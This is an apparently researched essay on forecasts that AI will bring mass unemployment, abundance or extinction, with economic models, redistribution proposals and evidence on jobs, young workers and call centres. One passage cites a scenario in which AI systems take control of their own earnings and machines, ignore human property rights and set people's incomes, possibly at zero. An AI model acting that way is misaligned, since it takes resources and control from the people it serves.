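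The commission projected that 88.7 million people would be in work by 1975, about 18 million more than in 1964. The actual figure, in the middle of a deep recession, was about 86 million, so the projection was somewhat too high but far closer than the committee's forecast. The sociologist Daniel Bell later wrote that the cybernetic revolution "quickly proved to be illusory" (quoted in Akarinohon's *The Triple Revolution*). Bell had sat on the commission and was hardly a neutral judge, but the job figures support his view.

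The two groups disagreed less about what to do. The commission also recommended a guaranteed minimum family income, along with public jobs for people no one else would hire.

### Hopes and fears about AI

Stories about AI contain similar pairings. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted their main hopes and fears into four pairs.

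| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against people |

Whether the hope or the fear in a pair comes true depends on who controls the machine. A translator who owns a machine that does her job can take the afternoon off, but if her employer owns it, she may be out of work. In a lecture, Dihal gave another reason why the hopes contain the fears. The qualities a machine would need to fulfil people's hopes would also allow it to choose not to. This explains the fear of uprising better than the fear of obsolescence, because a machine can put people out of work while doing what its owner wants.

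Abundance, job loss and extinction correspond roughly to ease, obsolescence and uprising. The advice to adopt AI quickly doesn't clearly fit the table, though the hope of getting ahead of one's colleagues is a mild form of dominance. Cave and Dihal were classifying stories rather than judging forecasts, but they warned that these ideas may be "quite detached from the reality of the technology" and still influence how people build and regulate it. That is plausible when few people know much about AI. *Scary Robots*, by Cave and Coughlan, reported a nationally representative British survey about eight such narratives, in which only 42% of respondents could give a plausible definition of AI.

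Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, measured how such hopes and fears changed in the New York Times between 1986 and 2016. From more than three million articles, they extracted over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated how relevant and optimistic it was, and marked any specific hopes or concerns, such as better healthcare or loss of control.

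Coverage of AI reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period, but some fears grew. The share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. Worries about jobs increased sharply in the later years, while the hope that AI would make work easier became less common. Hopes for healthcare and education grew alongside these fears.

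The trend in concern about loss of control is based on only 231 mentions in thirty years, and Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph if even one worker marked it. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about one in five marked paragraphs did not belong in that category. They found a similar rise in Reddit comments from 2010 to 2015, which gives the trend some support, but neither the New York Times nor Reddit represents the public.

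More recently, *Disappointment or hype* (Vicsek et al., 2026) found that three leading US daily newspapers were mostly cautious in tone and paid more attention to everyday uses than to speculative futures. Articles were more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors, so the tone seems to depend partly on whom reporters ask.

### AI as a religious apocalypse

The scholar of religion Robert Geraci compared predictions about AI with religious prophecy in a 2008 article on "Apocalyptic AI". He examined popular books in which the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil promised a paradise of intelligent machines and, later, an age when people would upload their minds into computers and escape death. Geraci recognised in these books the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, in which a perfect world replaces a corrupt one and the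 faithful receive new bodies.

*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) extends Geraci's comparison from optimists to people who fear AI, using a six-stage pattern. The world is in a bad state, a prophet announces a great change, people suffer trials, humanity comes close to destruction, a higher power intervenes, and utopia follows. In the AI version, the trials include mass job loss, a superintelligence that doesn't share human values nearly destroys humanity, an engineer intervenes by working out how to control it, and the utopia is abundance. Job loss, extinction risk and abundance are then stages of the same story, which may help explain why one speaker can move between them so easily.

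Thelot infers from the warnings' resemblance to the Book of Revelation that they matter less for policy than as a sign of old, repressed fears. This doesn't follow, because whether people can keep control of a superintelligence depends on how the machine works and what its builders do. One of Thelot's own examples of the pattern is a story in which scientists divert an approaching asteroid at the last second, but asteroids do hit the Earth, and astronomers are right to look for them.

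The argument would also apply to promises of abundance, which fit the pattern at least as well as warnings do, so anyone who ignores the warnings for this reason should ignore the promises too. Some warnings barely fit the pattern. For example, Yudkowsky forecasts that everyone will die if people build superhuman AI under present conditions, and his forecast doesn't include a rescue or a utopia.

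The comparison is more useful for spotting missing steps. If someone says that a few hard years will lead to universal plenty, a listener can ask what would happen in between. Thelot also asks who would get into the AI paradise, which is a question about policy.

### Do past false alarms make new ones less likely?

Thelot mentions a list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world. That list and the automation scare of the 1960s are natural reasons to doubt predictions about AI, since people have heard similar predictions before and they didn't come true.

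It is reasonable to doubt new alarms because earlier ones were false, but how much to doubt them depends on which earlier alarms one counts. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for someone who starts with no idea how often such warnings come true. The chance that the next warning is true is the number of true warnings so far plus one, divided by the total number of warnings plus two. If people had warned three times that machines would end work and been wrong each time, the next warning would still have a one in five chance of being true. After 200 false alarms, the chance would be about one in 200. But the rule assumes that the warnings are all of the same kind, so the count should not include failed prophecies of the Second Coming, which are very poor evidence about computers.

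Past false alarms are weaker evidence about extinction than about mass unemployment. A list of past extinction warnings can contain only false alarms, because nobody would have survived a correct one to write the list, whereas mass unemployment would leave plenty of witnesses. There is similar reason to doubt promises, since neither the cheap electricity Strauss predicted nor the short working week Keynes predicted has arrived.

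The economist Wassily Leontief thought the automation commission had relied too much on past trends. In a review of its work in The New York Review of Books in December 1966, he imagined a similar commission meeting in 1907 to consider the future of horses. The number of American horses had always gone up, each horse was eating more oats, and working hours were falling. By extending those trends, the commission would have forecast plenty of work for horses. Earlier inventions would also have reassured it. Brynjolfsson and McAfee note in *Labor in the Second Machine Age* that the number of horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, even as the telegraph replaced the Pony Express and railways replaced stagecoaches. Then cars, trucks and tractors took over most of the work horses still did, and the employment of horses collapsed.

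Earlier alarms about machines replacing human work proved wrong largely because machines took over some tasks and people moved to others. The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* describes the Milwaukee-Matic, a famous machine from the 1960s scare that shaped metal by following instructions on punched paper tape. It couldn't teach a class or draft a contract. If a machine could do every task, displaced workers could not move to tasks that only people can do, and the record of narrower machines would be a poor guide. Economists disagree about whether people would still find paid work in that case, and anyone who predicts such a machine still has to show that it is coming.

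Leontief didn't think people had to share the fate of the horses, because people can vote on how to divide what the machines produce. He also remarked that a horse that owned stocks and bonds would have kept prospering long after the others lost their jobs.

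## Can mass unemployment, abundance and extinction all be real possibilities?

All three can be real possibilities. A surgeon doesn't contradict himself by telling a patient that an operation will probably cure her, but may leave her with a limp and could kill her, and forecasts about AI can work the same way.

*Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, by Wynne and Derr of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, charts American output per person since 1870 and four possible paths from the same starting point to 2050. The first continues the historical growth rate of about 1.9% a year. The second adds 0.3 percentage points a year for a decade, which would leave the average American only a few thousand dollars better off by 2050. In the third, machines learn to produce everything and end scarcity, and in the fourth, humans go extinct. Writing in 2025, Wynne and Derr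 saw little empirical evidence for either of these extremes.

Groups of experts also see more than one outcome as possible. Each month, the Forecasting Research Institute asks several hundred of them to compare AI's eventual importance with that of past technologies. According to Money and Banking's *Productivity and employment*, they most often say AI will matter as much as electricity and the car, but they also give a roughly one-in-three chance that it will matter as much as the printing press.

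### A tree of possible futures

A probability tree shows how one person can take all three outcomes seriously. Suppose, using invented numbers for illustration, that a forecaster sees a 10% chance that AI kills everyone. If that doesn't happen, she sees a 50% chance that machines take over nearly all work. If they do, she thinks it is equally likely that most people share in the gains or that a few owners keep them.

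| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 10% | 10% |
| Near-full automation, gains widely shared | 90% × 50% × 50% | 22.5% |
| Near-full automation, wealth concentrated | 90% × 50% × 50% | 22.5% |
| Gradual change | 90% × 50% | 45% |

The four chances add up to 100%, so she can consistently consider all four outcomes possible. She can honestly give an alarming interview about jobs, because she sees a 45% chance that machines will do nearly all the work, and then give a hopeful talk about abundance. But someone who hears only one will get a poor idea of what she expects.

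If she raises the chance of extinction to 20%, her other chances have to shrink. With the same two coin tosses, the two automation outcomes fall to 20% each, and gradual change falls to 40%. The tree also makes it easier to notice what a forecast leaves out. Amodei left out both gradual change and concentrated wealth when he said that AI might destroy humanity but that things would otherwise go "really, really great", though he has warned about inequality elsewhere.

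A tree like this sorts futures by where they end, but some of the outcomes could also follow one another. A person could lose her job to AI, enjoy some very cheap goods and later die in a catastrophe. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) describes a possible sequence. AI begins as a tool, then takes over some essential tasks, and then all of them. Later, AI systems might come to control their own earnings and machines, so that growth speeds up but people no longer benefit from it. In the last scenario, the systems ignore human property rights altogether and set people's incomes as they like, "potentially at zero".

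### How wages can fall while output doubles

Job loss and plenty can occur on the same branch of the tree. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of goods and services a year and workers receive 60% of the income. This percentage is the *labour share*. The rest goes to the owners of capital such as machines, buildings and software. Now suppose automation doubles output to 200 but cuts the labour share to 20%.

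| | Before | After automation | After a transfer of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Workers' income | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Capital owners' income | 40 | 160 | 140 |

The country is twice as rich, yet its workers have lost a third of their income. If hourly pay stayed the same, a third of the work would be gone. To restore the workers' old income, the government would have to transfer 20 of the owners' 160 units to them, or 12.5% of the owners' income. The owners would still have three and a half times as much as before. Giving workers 60% of the larger total would require a transfer of 80 units, half of all capital income.

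A falling labour share doesn't always mean falling wages. In this example, total wages drop only if the share falls below 30%, and at 50% they would rise from 60 to 100. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that the US labour share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, and estimates that further automation would raise average wages even as the share kept falling. Some workers could still lose out, because pay can fall in particular industries while the average rises. A labour share of 20% would be far below the 2019 level.

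Ordinary economic policy might not help much with this kind of unemployment. MishTalk's *Fed's Lisa Cook warns Fed might not be able to counter AI* quotes Cook, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, as saying that growth could remain strong while unemployment rises. The American automation commission of 1966 blamed unemployment on weak demand, which a central bank can counter by cutting interest rates. Cook warned that if firms are selling plenty but need fewer people, cutting rates may add to inflation.

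The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, thinks the labour share could eventually fall almost to zero. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that computers can do every kind of work if they have enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Once computers do all the work that growth depends on, output is close to a simple sum:

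output = A × (computing power + human work)

Here A is what one unit of computing power produces, and human work is measured by the computing power needed to replace it. If people and computers each supply one unit, workers earn half of all income. If computers supply 99 units and people still supply one, workers earn 1%. Workers still earn A, but almost all the growth has gone to the computers' owners.

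### Sharing the gains

Moving 20 units out of 160 would take a law, and the people who would pay have the most money to spend on opposing it. Growiec and colleagues point out that owners could move their capital abroad and would have a reason to lobby for payments that grow more slowly than their profits. Workers would have less to bargain with, since a strike does little harm to a firm that doesn't need them. They could still vote, which Leontief said horses could not, but only in their own country. If foreign firms own the AI and the robots, much of the income leaves the country before its government can share it out. Growiec and colleagues note that it makes no difference to residents whether foreigners or autonomous machines keep the money.

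The best-known proposal is universal basic income, the regular payment from the state that Altman considered in 2014. No country has adopted it permanently. Trials have generally found that such payments improve well-being and do little to discourage work, but the trials can't show much about a world without jobs, because participants can still look for work.

How a government pays for a basic income matters as much as the payment itself. Giving everyone the same sum leaves the gap between a rich and a poor person unchanged, so the tax that funds it has to narrow the gap. The payment also has to grow with output. If it stays fixed, a basic income that equals a tenth of output when output is 100 will equal only a twentieth when output reaches 200.

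Universal basic capital avoids the second problem by giving people a share of the income from capital instead of a fixed sum, so their payments rise with profits. Growiec and colleagues favour it, along with a basic income paid for by taxes on capital. They add the condition that nobody may sell or accumulate the shares, because otherwise people short of cash would sell theirs and ownership would become concentrated again. Restrepo similarly suggests that a country treat computing power as a public resource, like land, and distribute the returns.

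Other proposals would tax things such as robots, chips, energy or tokens (the small pieces of text that AI models process). Amodei's proposed tax of about 3% on AI companies' revenue resembles a token tax. Growiec and colleagues think a token tax could reduce inequality at first, because very few people own the leading AI companies. But in their model, software eventually becomes so plentiful that most income goes to the owners of scarce hardware, and a tax on AI services then raises very little.

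Elon Musk prefers the phrase "universal high income". *Musks radikala AI-plan får stöd av kryptoförespråkare* (Colliander, 2026) reports that he wrote on X in April 2026 that federal cheques providing such an income were the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI, and that economists rejected the idea. Musk's answer to the worry about inflation is that AI and robots would raise output, according to *Elon Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans in AI-driven economy* (Mullick, 2026). This logic is sound as far as it goes, since prices needn't rise if a government hands out 10% more money and shops have 10% more to sell. But stable prices don't determine how large each cheque is, or whether a former bus driver can buy as much of what the robots make as their owner can.

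At the White House on September 29, Musk had just predicted an "age of abundance" in which everyone in the world would have better medical care than he did when a reporter called out, "Not if they haven't got a job". Musk replied that jobs had always changed, which didn't address how people without jobs would pay for care. *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare* (Stanciuc, 2026) pointed out that 26.7 million Americans had gone the whole of the previous year without health insurance, even though the US already spends almost twice as much on care per person as comparable rich countries.

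### Would people run out of work?

The automation branches so far rest on the assumption that machines can replace nearly everyone. Whether they can depends a great deal on the last few tasks. If building a house takes ten steps and machines do nine of them almost for free, but only people can do the tenth, those people limit how many houses get built and can charge a lot for their work. Growiec and colleagues find the same pattern when they model partial automation. Workers move into the tasks that machines can't do, and the labour share recovers after a period of higher inequality. If machines learn the tenth step too, the labour share heads towards zero. The move from 90% to 100% automation may therefore affect workers more than all the earlier automation did.

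**New tasks.** In a 2026 speech, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr argued that innovation may hurt some workers in the short run but has led to widely shared gains in the long run (Federal Reserve, 2026). About six in ten of today's jobs didn't exist in 1940. But an AI that can learn any task can also learn the new ones, perhaps before people do.

**Rising demand.** Lower prices can also create work, as the executives who invoked the Jevons paradox hoped. Farming employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% now. As food became cheaper, people could eat only so much, so they spent the savings on other things, which created other work for former farm workers. This works only while people are needed to make those other things. Displaced workers also need an income before they can add to demand, and the Triple Revolution committee worried in 1964 that they wouldn't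 have one.

**Comparative advantage** is the only one of these arguments that applies even when machines are better at everything. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in an hour a chip can write 100 contracts or teach 10 lessons, while a teacher can write one contract or teach one lesson. Each lesson the chip teaches means ten fewer contracts, but each lesson the teacher teaches means only one fewer. It therefore makes sense for her to teach and for the chip to write contracts. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* explains this in terms of the limits on people's time and AI's computing power.

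Her pay has a ceiling, though. The chip needs a tenth of an hour to teach a lesson, so if chip time costs $200 an hour, the chip can teach the lesson for $20 and nobody has to pay her more than that. When chip time falls to $20 an hour, the ceiling falls to $2. She still has a comparative advantage in teaching, but she may not be able to live on it. *Why I'm worried about job loss* argues that the principle guarantees nothing about wages, the number of jobs or who receives the gains. *On comparative advantage and AGI* argues that no economic law ensures as many jobs as people who want them, and notes that people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer of them. The Noahpinion blog is often cited for the optimistic side, but *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* later clarified that the blog had called well-paid work for everyone possible, not certain.

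Whether $2 a lesson is a disaster depends on what $2 buys, so the prices of land and energy matter a lot. Restrepo argues that workers as a group can't earn less than they did before AGI, because they could always set up a zone without AI and work as they used to. He concedes that this argument fails if the economy also depends on other scarce resources, since the zone would have to compete for them with the AI economy outside. He thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AI would help produce more energy and partly because the total of wages and income from land would still rise. That total is less reassuring for tenants, because they don't receive the income from land.

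Noahpinion warns that data centres could compete with people for land, food and energy, and make human work worth less and less. If a machine can do a worker's job using $1 of electricity an hour, she can earn no more than $8 in an eight-hour day. She can live well on that if AI has made food and housing nearly free, but she can't survive on it if data centres have outbid farmers for land and households for power, however cheap films, software and legal advice have become.

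Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, accepts that past automation raised average wages but argues that AGI could lower them. As the number of AI workers grows, each extra worker would add less to output, and pay would fall. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites his estimates of a 33% chance that wages fall below what a person needs to survive within 20 years, and a 67% chance within a century. These are one researcher's estimates for a situation nobody has observed, so the exact percentages don't deserve much trust. Wages also aren't the only source of income, so a person whose work is worth almost nothing can still live comfortably if she owns enough shares or receives a large enough payment from the state.

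The economist Alex Imas thinks people will keep paying for human contact. *What will be scarce?* begins with Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this had been a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store. Customers seemed to want handwritten notes and somewhere pleasant to sit. Imas expects that as AI makes ordinary products cheap, people will spend more on what he calls the relational sector, which includes teaching, nursing, therapy, live performance and craft. In research he cites, rising incomes account for over three quarters of past shifts between sectors, and rich households already spend disproportionately on restaurants, entertainment and education.

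He also has experimental evidence. When he and his colleagues asked people to bid for art prints, being the only copy added 44% to the value of a print made by a person but only 21% to one made with AI. This suggests that people don't see machine-made work as truly scarce even when there is just one copy. But people value art partly because of who made it, which is less clearly true of a tax return.

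Restrepo doubts that the preference for people would survive a big enough gap in quality. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a vastly better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch, and presumably most wouldn't. Noahpinion describes passengers paying extra for a driverless Waymo to avoid dealing with a human driver, and suggests that children who grow up with AI tutors will probably care less about human contact. Philip Trammell, who has written about labour as a luxury, replied to Imas that the rich have hired more human services than the poor since the Dark Ages. People are now hundreds of times richer than they were then, yet they spend almost nothing on human performers. Trammell thinks this is because inventors keep coming up with new things to buy, and that AI would speed them up.

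Imas claims only that human work will remain a substantial part of a rich economy, not that the labour share will stay where it is. That claim is quite plausible, since the sectors he has in mind already employ nearly 50 million Americans. He is more worried about developing countries, whose economies rely on making standard goods that AI and robots would make cheaper. Even in rich countries, customers can pay for human contact only if they have money, so his argument depends on who receives the income from the machines.

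### How quickly could it happen?

These arguments all concern what machines could do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect the pace of change to depend more on people and organisations than on AI's abilities. Medicine is their main example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still have to go through clinical trials that take years. Kapoor and his colleagues don't see this delay as a reason to relax, and ask whether researchers could safely do some of the testing on computers and how regulators would have to change.

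*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, argues that electricity and the internet were also "normal" technologies, despite their enormous effects. Its view is therefore compatible with a great deal of disruption. Accepting it would shift some probability on the tree from near-full automation to gradual change, at least for the next few decades.

The argument is stronger for hospitals than for work that people do entirely on computers. An old insurance company may need ten years to reorganise around AI, but a new competitor doesn't have to. *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Altman described entrepreneurs in India who are trying to build companies with no employees. Slow institutions could also delay the remedies, for example if a parliament takes ten years to agree on a tax.

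The pace of automation matters to workers even if the end result is the same. In Restrepo's model, a shortage of computing power makes the transition smooth, because firms automate a task only when they can afford the chips, which gives workers time to move to other work. If chips are plentiful but better algorithms are still needed, firms automate each task as soon as someone finds an algorithm for it, and wages for that skill can drop suddenly. Employment figures so far show no sudden collapse, which is consistent with either a slow transition or the early part of a fast one.

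### When the messages do conflict

Contradictions are easiest to check when forecasts include dates. Altman expects a painful few years followed by new kinds of work, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects about ten years of upheaval on the way to a "new renaissance". Each forecast is consistent because the hardship comes first. A consultant would be inconsistent, however, to say that AI will do all legal work by 2030 and also advise a teenager to begin seven years of legal training. Anyone who promises cures for most diseases within five years must also expect clinical trials to become much faster.

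Musk's predictions have this problem. He has said that work will become optional and that the unemployed will need federal cheques, but in September he argued that AI would boost demand for human labour, according to Hilotin, in *Elon Musk*. Both could happen if a hiring boom came before the end of work, but then he would need to say roughly when the boom would end and work would start to disappear.

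Forecasts of extinction and abundance can also conflict because they are too certain. Nobody can consistently put the chance of extinction by 2050 at 70% and the chance that everyone is living in plenty in 2050 at 50%, because the two outcomes exclude each other and their probabilities add up to 120%. People who say that AI "will" do both make the same mistake without the numbers. This is a contradiction only when one person makes both claims. When Messer announces a magical age and Yudkowsky expects everyone to die, they disagree with each other, but neither contradicts himself. A listener who thinks of them both as "the AI people" may mistake their disagreement for a contradiction. Whether people who warn about AI while building it are hypocrites is a separate question, because a hypocrite's forecast can still be consistent.

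Some promises of abundance never explain who would receive it. Communications of the ACM's *Three AI Futures* criticises a book by S. M. Sohn in which automation ends poverty and inequality by producing food, energy and goods at almost no cost. Sohn relies on a basic income to prevent unrest, but isn't worried that a government or criminal group might seize the machines and use them to oppress everyone else. Altman has said he wants to make AI "too cheap to meter", the phrase Strauss used about electricity in 1954. Electricity never became that cheap, and even if AI does, people will still need money for rent.

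## What has AI done to jobs so far?

AI has not caused mass unemployment. It may have made it harder for young Americans to get a first job in fields such as programming and customer service, though economists disagree about how much of that is due to AI.

Most studies sort occupations by *exposure*, roughly the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Bookkeeping is highly exposed and construction is not. Workers in exposed occupations won't necessarily lose their jobs, since AI may just help them get more done. Researchers check whether more exposed occupations have done worse than others since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

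### The labour market as a whole

The Budget Lab at Yale, a nonpartisan research centre, tracks the share of American workers in each occupation. If AI were replacing office workers on a large scale, the share in jobs highly exposed to AI should fall. The lab's researchers wrote in an article for Brookings that the shares in high, medium and low-exposure jobs had stayed "remarkably steady" over ChatGPT's first 33 months. They also found that the mix of occupations had changed much as it had in the early years of the personal computer and the internet, according to Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025). EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the lab's update of October 14, 2026 still found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment.

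That is good evidence against a sudden collapse in employment. It is less reassuring about the long run, because computers and the internet eventually changed office work a great deal.

Some national figures are a little worse. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists 18 occupations, with about ten million jobs, as exposed to AI. Employment in these occupations fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026). If they had grown as fast as total employment, they would have had about 100,000 more jobs.

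Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) looked at a wider group of office industries, including banking, software and consulting. These industries added an average of 569,000 jobs a year in the 2010s but lost 191,000 a year over the three years to early 2026. AI probably didn't start the decline, because it began around the time ChatGPT appeared, before companies had much chance to use it. Many companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, but Axios thought the decline had gone on too long for that to fully explain it, so AI may have prolonged it.

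Nine in ten company executives said AI had not changed employment or productivity at their firm in the previous three years, according to *Firm Data on AI*, a February 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues. The paper reports on a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. These executives used AI for an average of only an hour and a half a week. The survey has no comparison group of firms without AI, so the results depend on executives' own sense of what would have happened otherwise.

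The same executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected it to add 0.5%. The executives' answers varied considerably. In NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, roughly 60% of firms expected no effect, about 15% expected a cut of less than 5%, and around 5% expected a larger one. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives, who also expected small declines. Large companies planned to cut more routine clerical jobs, while smaller companies planned to add technical ones.

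### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a paper by three Stanford economists who first published their results in August 2025 and updated them a year later. They use records from ADP, a large American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month up to June 2026, and rank occupations by exposure to AI before dividing them into fifths.

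Between November 2022 and June 2026, total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers in exposed occupations had no comparable shortfall.

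Employment among these young people fell by 11% because companies hired fewer people, so the 19% figure does not mean that 19% of them lost their jobs. Young workers in exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose them. Most of the harm therefore fell on people who were never hired. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) also found weaker demand for new staff in highly exposed occupations, especially in junior roles.

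One reason to suspect that AI contributed to the job losses is that they are concentrated in occupations where people use it to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people mainly use it to help with their own work. The gap also remains when the Stanford economists exclude technology companies and computer occupations.

Critics responded to the first version immediately, as Fortune (2026) reported, and the update answers some objections better than others.

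- **Interest rates.** The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, and higher rates discourage hiring. But the occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. Adjusting for this sensitivity barely changes the result.
- **Education.** Exposed jobs tend to need a degree, so graduates might be struggling for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. Adjusting for education halves the gap between the most and least exposed fifths, from 18 percentage points to 9. However, if AI is good at exactly what universities teach, this adjustment also removes part of AI's own effect. The true figure could lie anywhere between the two, or outside them if something else is at work.
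- **Earlier trends.** Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and then fell back. Their position relative to the least exposed has dropped by about 30 points since mid-2020, of which about 13 only undid the boom. The other 17 took it below its level before the pandemic.
- **The sample.** ADP's clients in the study are larger than typical American firms. From 2022 to 2024 the gap was about 13 points in the payroll data but only about 2 in a large national survey, too small to distinguish from zero.

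The last objection seems the most serious, because it suggests that the payroll figures may exaggerate what has happened nationally. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results "early, descriptive indicators" and don't claim to have measured AI's effect.

Evidence on new graduates is mixed too. Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, worried that the class of 2026 might face the highest graduate unemployment in years. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, checked this against the US government's monthly household survey for June, July and August. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump from earlier summers, and it didn't rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The conclusion was the same when they included people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one.

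But *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that early employment fell by five percentage points among new graduates from the most AI-exposed majors, and their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries. Both findings can be right, because Fairlie and Wu averaged over all recent graduates, including those whose degrees have little to do with what AI can do. Also, a computer science graduate who works in a shop doesn't count as unemployed, even though she earns less than she expected.

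Economists don't agree on whether AI has changed pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), written by two employees of the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It found that real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023 in occupations where people use AI heavily, relative to the others, with no detectable effect on employment. In the Stanford study, by contrast, employment changed but basic pay hardly did. The results may differ partly because an average over workers of all ages hides what happens to the youngest, and because the Stanford pay data leave out bonuses and overtime.

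### How a large loss can disappear in the total

If the payroll figures are right, workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them were in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI in November 2022. This group was therefore at most 57 of every 1,000 workers. If their jobs had grown like those of other young workers, the 57 would have become about 63 by June 2026. By the same figures, they fell to about 51 instead.

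The missing 12 are a fifth of the group but only about 1% of the original 1,000, and total employment grew by 60 over the same period. The labour market would therefore look healthy to anyone who saw only the total, though a young person who had trained for one of the missing jobs would reasonably disagree.

Men and women may also fare differently. In *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations*, Smith (2026) reported that men's employment had grown faster than women's in the American occupations most exposed to AI, and that workers without a bachelor's degree accounted for most of the difference.

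### Call centres

Customer support seemed easy to automate, since AI can talk and answer questions. Altman said the work would be "totally gone", according to *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (Sellers, 2026).

The world's call-centre workforce has shrunk slightly. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, from October 2026, puts it 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The workforce was smaller than a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarters, and in no other quarter in records going back to 2009. The decline began in rich countries as AI chatbots spread. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment grew alongside other office work before ChatGPT, then stalled or shrank while other office work kept growing, so a general slump in office jobs can't explain the decline.

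Yet the Philippines, one of the world's main suppliers of call-centre work, is still hiring. *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) reports that the country's industry association counted 1.68 million workers, an increase of about 60,000 (4%) in 2025.

Both can be true because some jobs can disappear worldwide while others move to the Philippines. For example, an American bank with 100 agents in Ohio might buy a chatbot that handles 40% of the calls, close the Ohio office and hire 60 people in Manila to handle the rest. The United States would lose 100 jobs and the Philippines would gain 60, leaving 40 fewer worldwide.

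The real figures are at least compatible with this. About three quarters of the Philippine industry's clients are in the United States, according to Manila Bulletin (2025). The number of American customer service representatives fell by nearly 4%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000, according to government figures cited by Contact Center Pipeline (2026). But nobody has shown that those jobs went to Manila. The Philippine count includes back-office work as well as phone calls, and it covers a single year, while the global decline has lasted since late 2023.

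Rising demand might also protect some of these jobs. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist J.C. Punongbayan suggested that cheaper service could bring Philippine firms new clients, though demand might grow only slightly. A 2025 study found that support workers with an AI assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour. At that rate, a company would need 13% fewer workers to handle the same number of issues, or 15% more issues to keep everyone busy.

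There are signs that growth in the Philippine outsourcing industry is slowing. Ammachchi (2026) noted in *The Philippine Paradox* that revenue was still rising while employment grew more slowly, as one would expect if each worker handled more. The industry has also cut its best-case target for 2028 from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million. But the old target would have required growth of 9.6% a year, compared with 3.7% in 2025, so it was probably too ambitious anyway, as Punongbayan argued in The Straits Times. American proposals to discourage offshoring could also make clients hesitate. And the industry's growth doesn't prove that AI has done no harm, because it might have grown faster without AI.

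The workers who leave have few good options. Revelio Labs found that among those in middle-income countries who move to another kind of job, only about one in nine reach better-paid work such as technical support or software. Half end up in other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

*AI washing* of layoffs means blaming AI for job cuts that would have happened anyway. Companies have a motive to do this, because telling investors that AI has made 500 jobs unnecessary sounds better than admitting that sales are falling or that managers hired too many people in 2021. Semafor's *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (2026) reported that many economists suspected companies of doing this. Rogelberg's *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it* (2026) reported that the Yale findings added to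 this suspicion, because layoffs blamed on AI were making news while the national figures barely moved.

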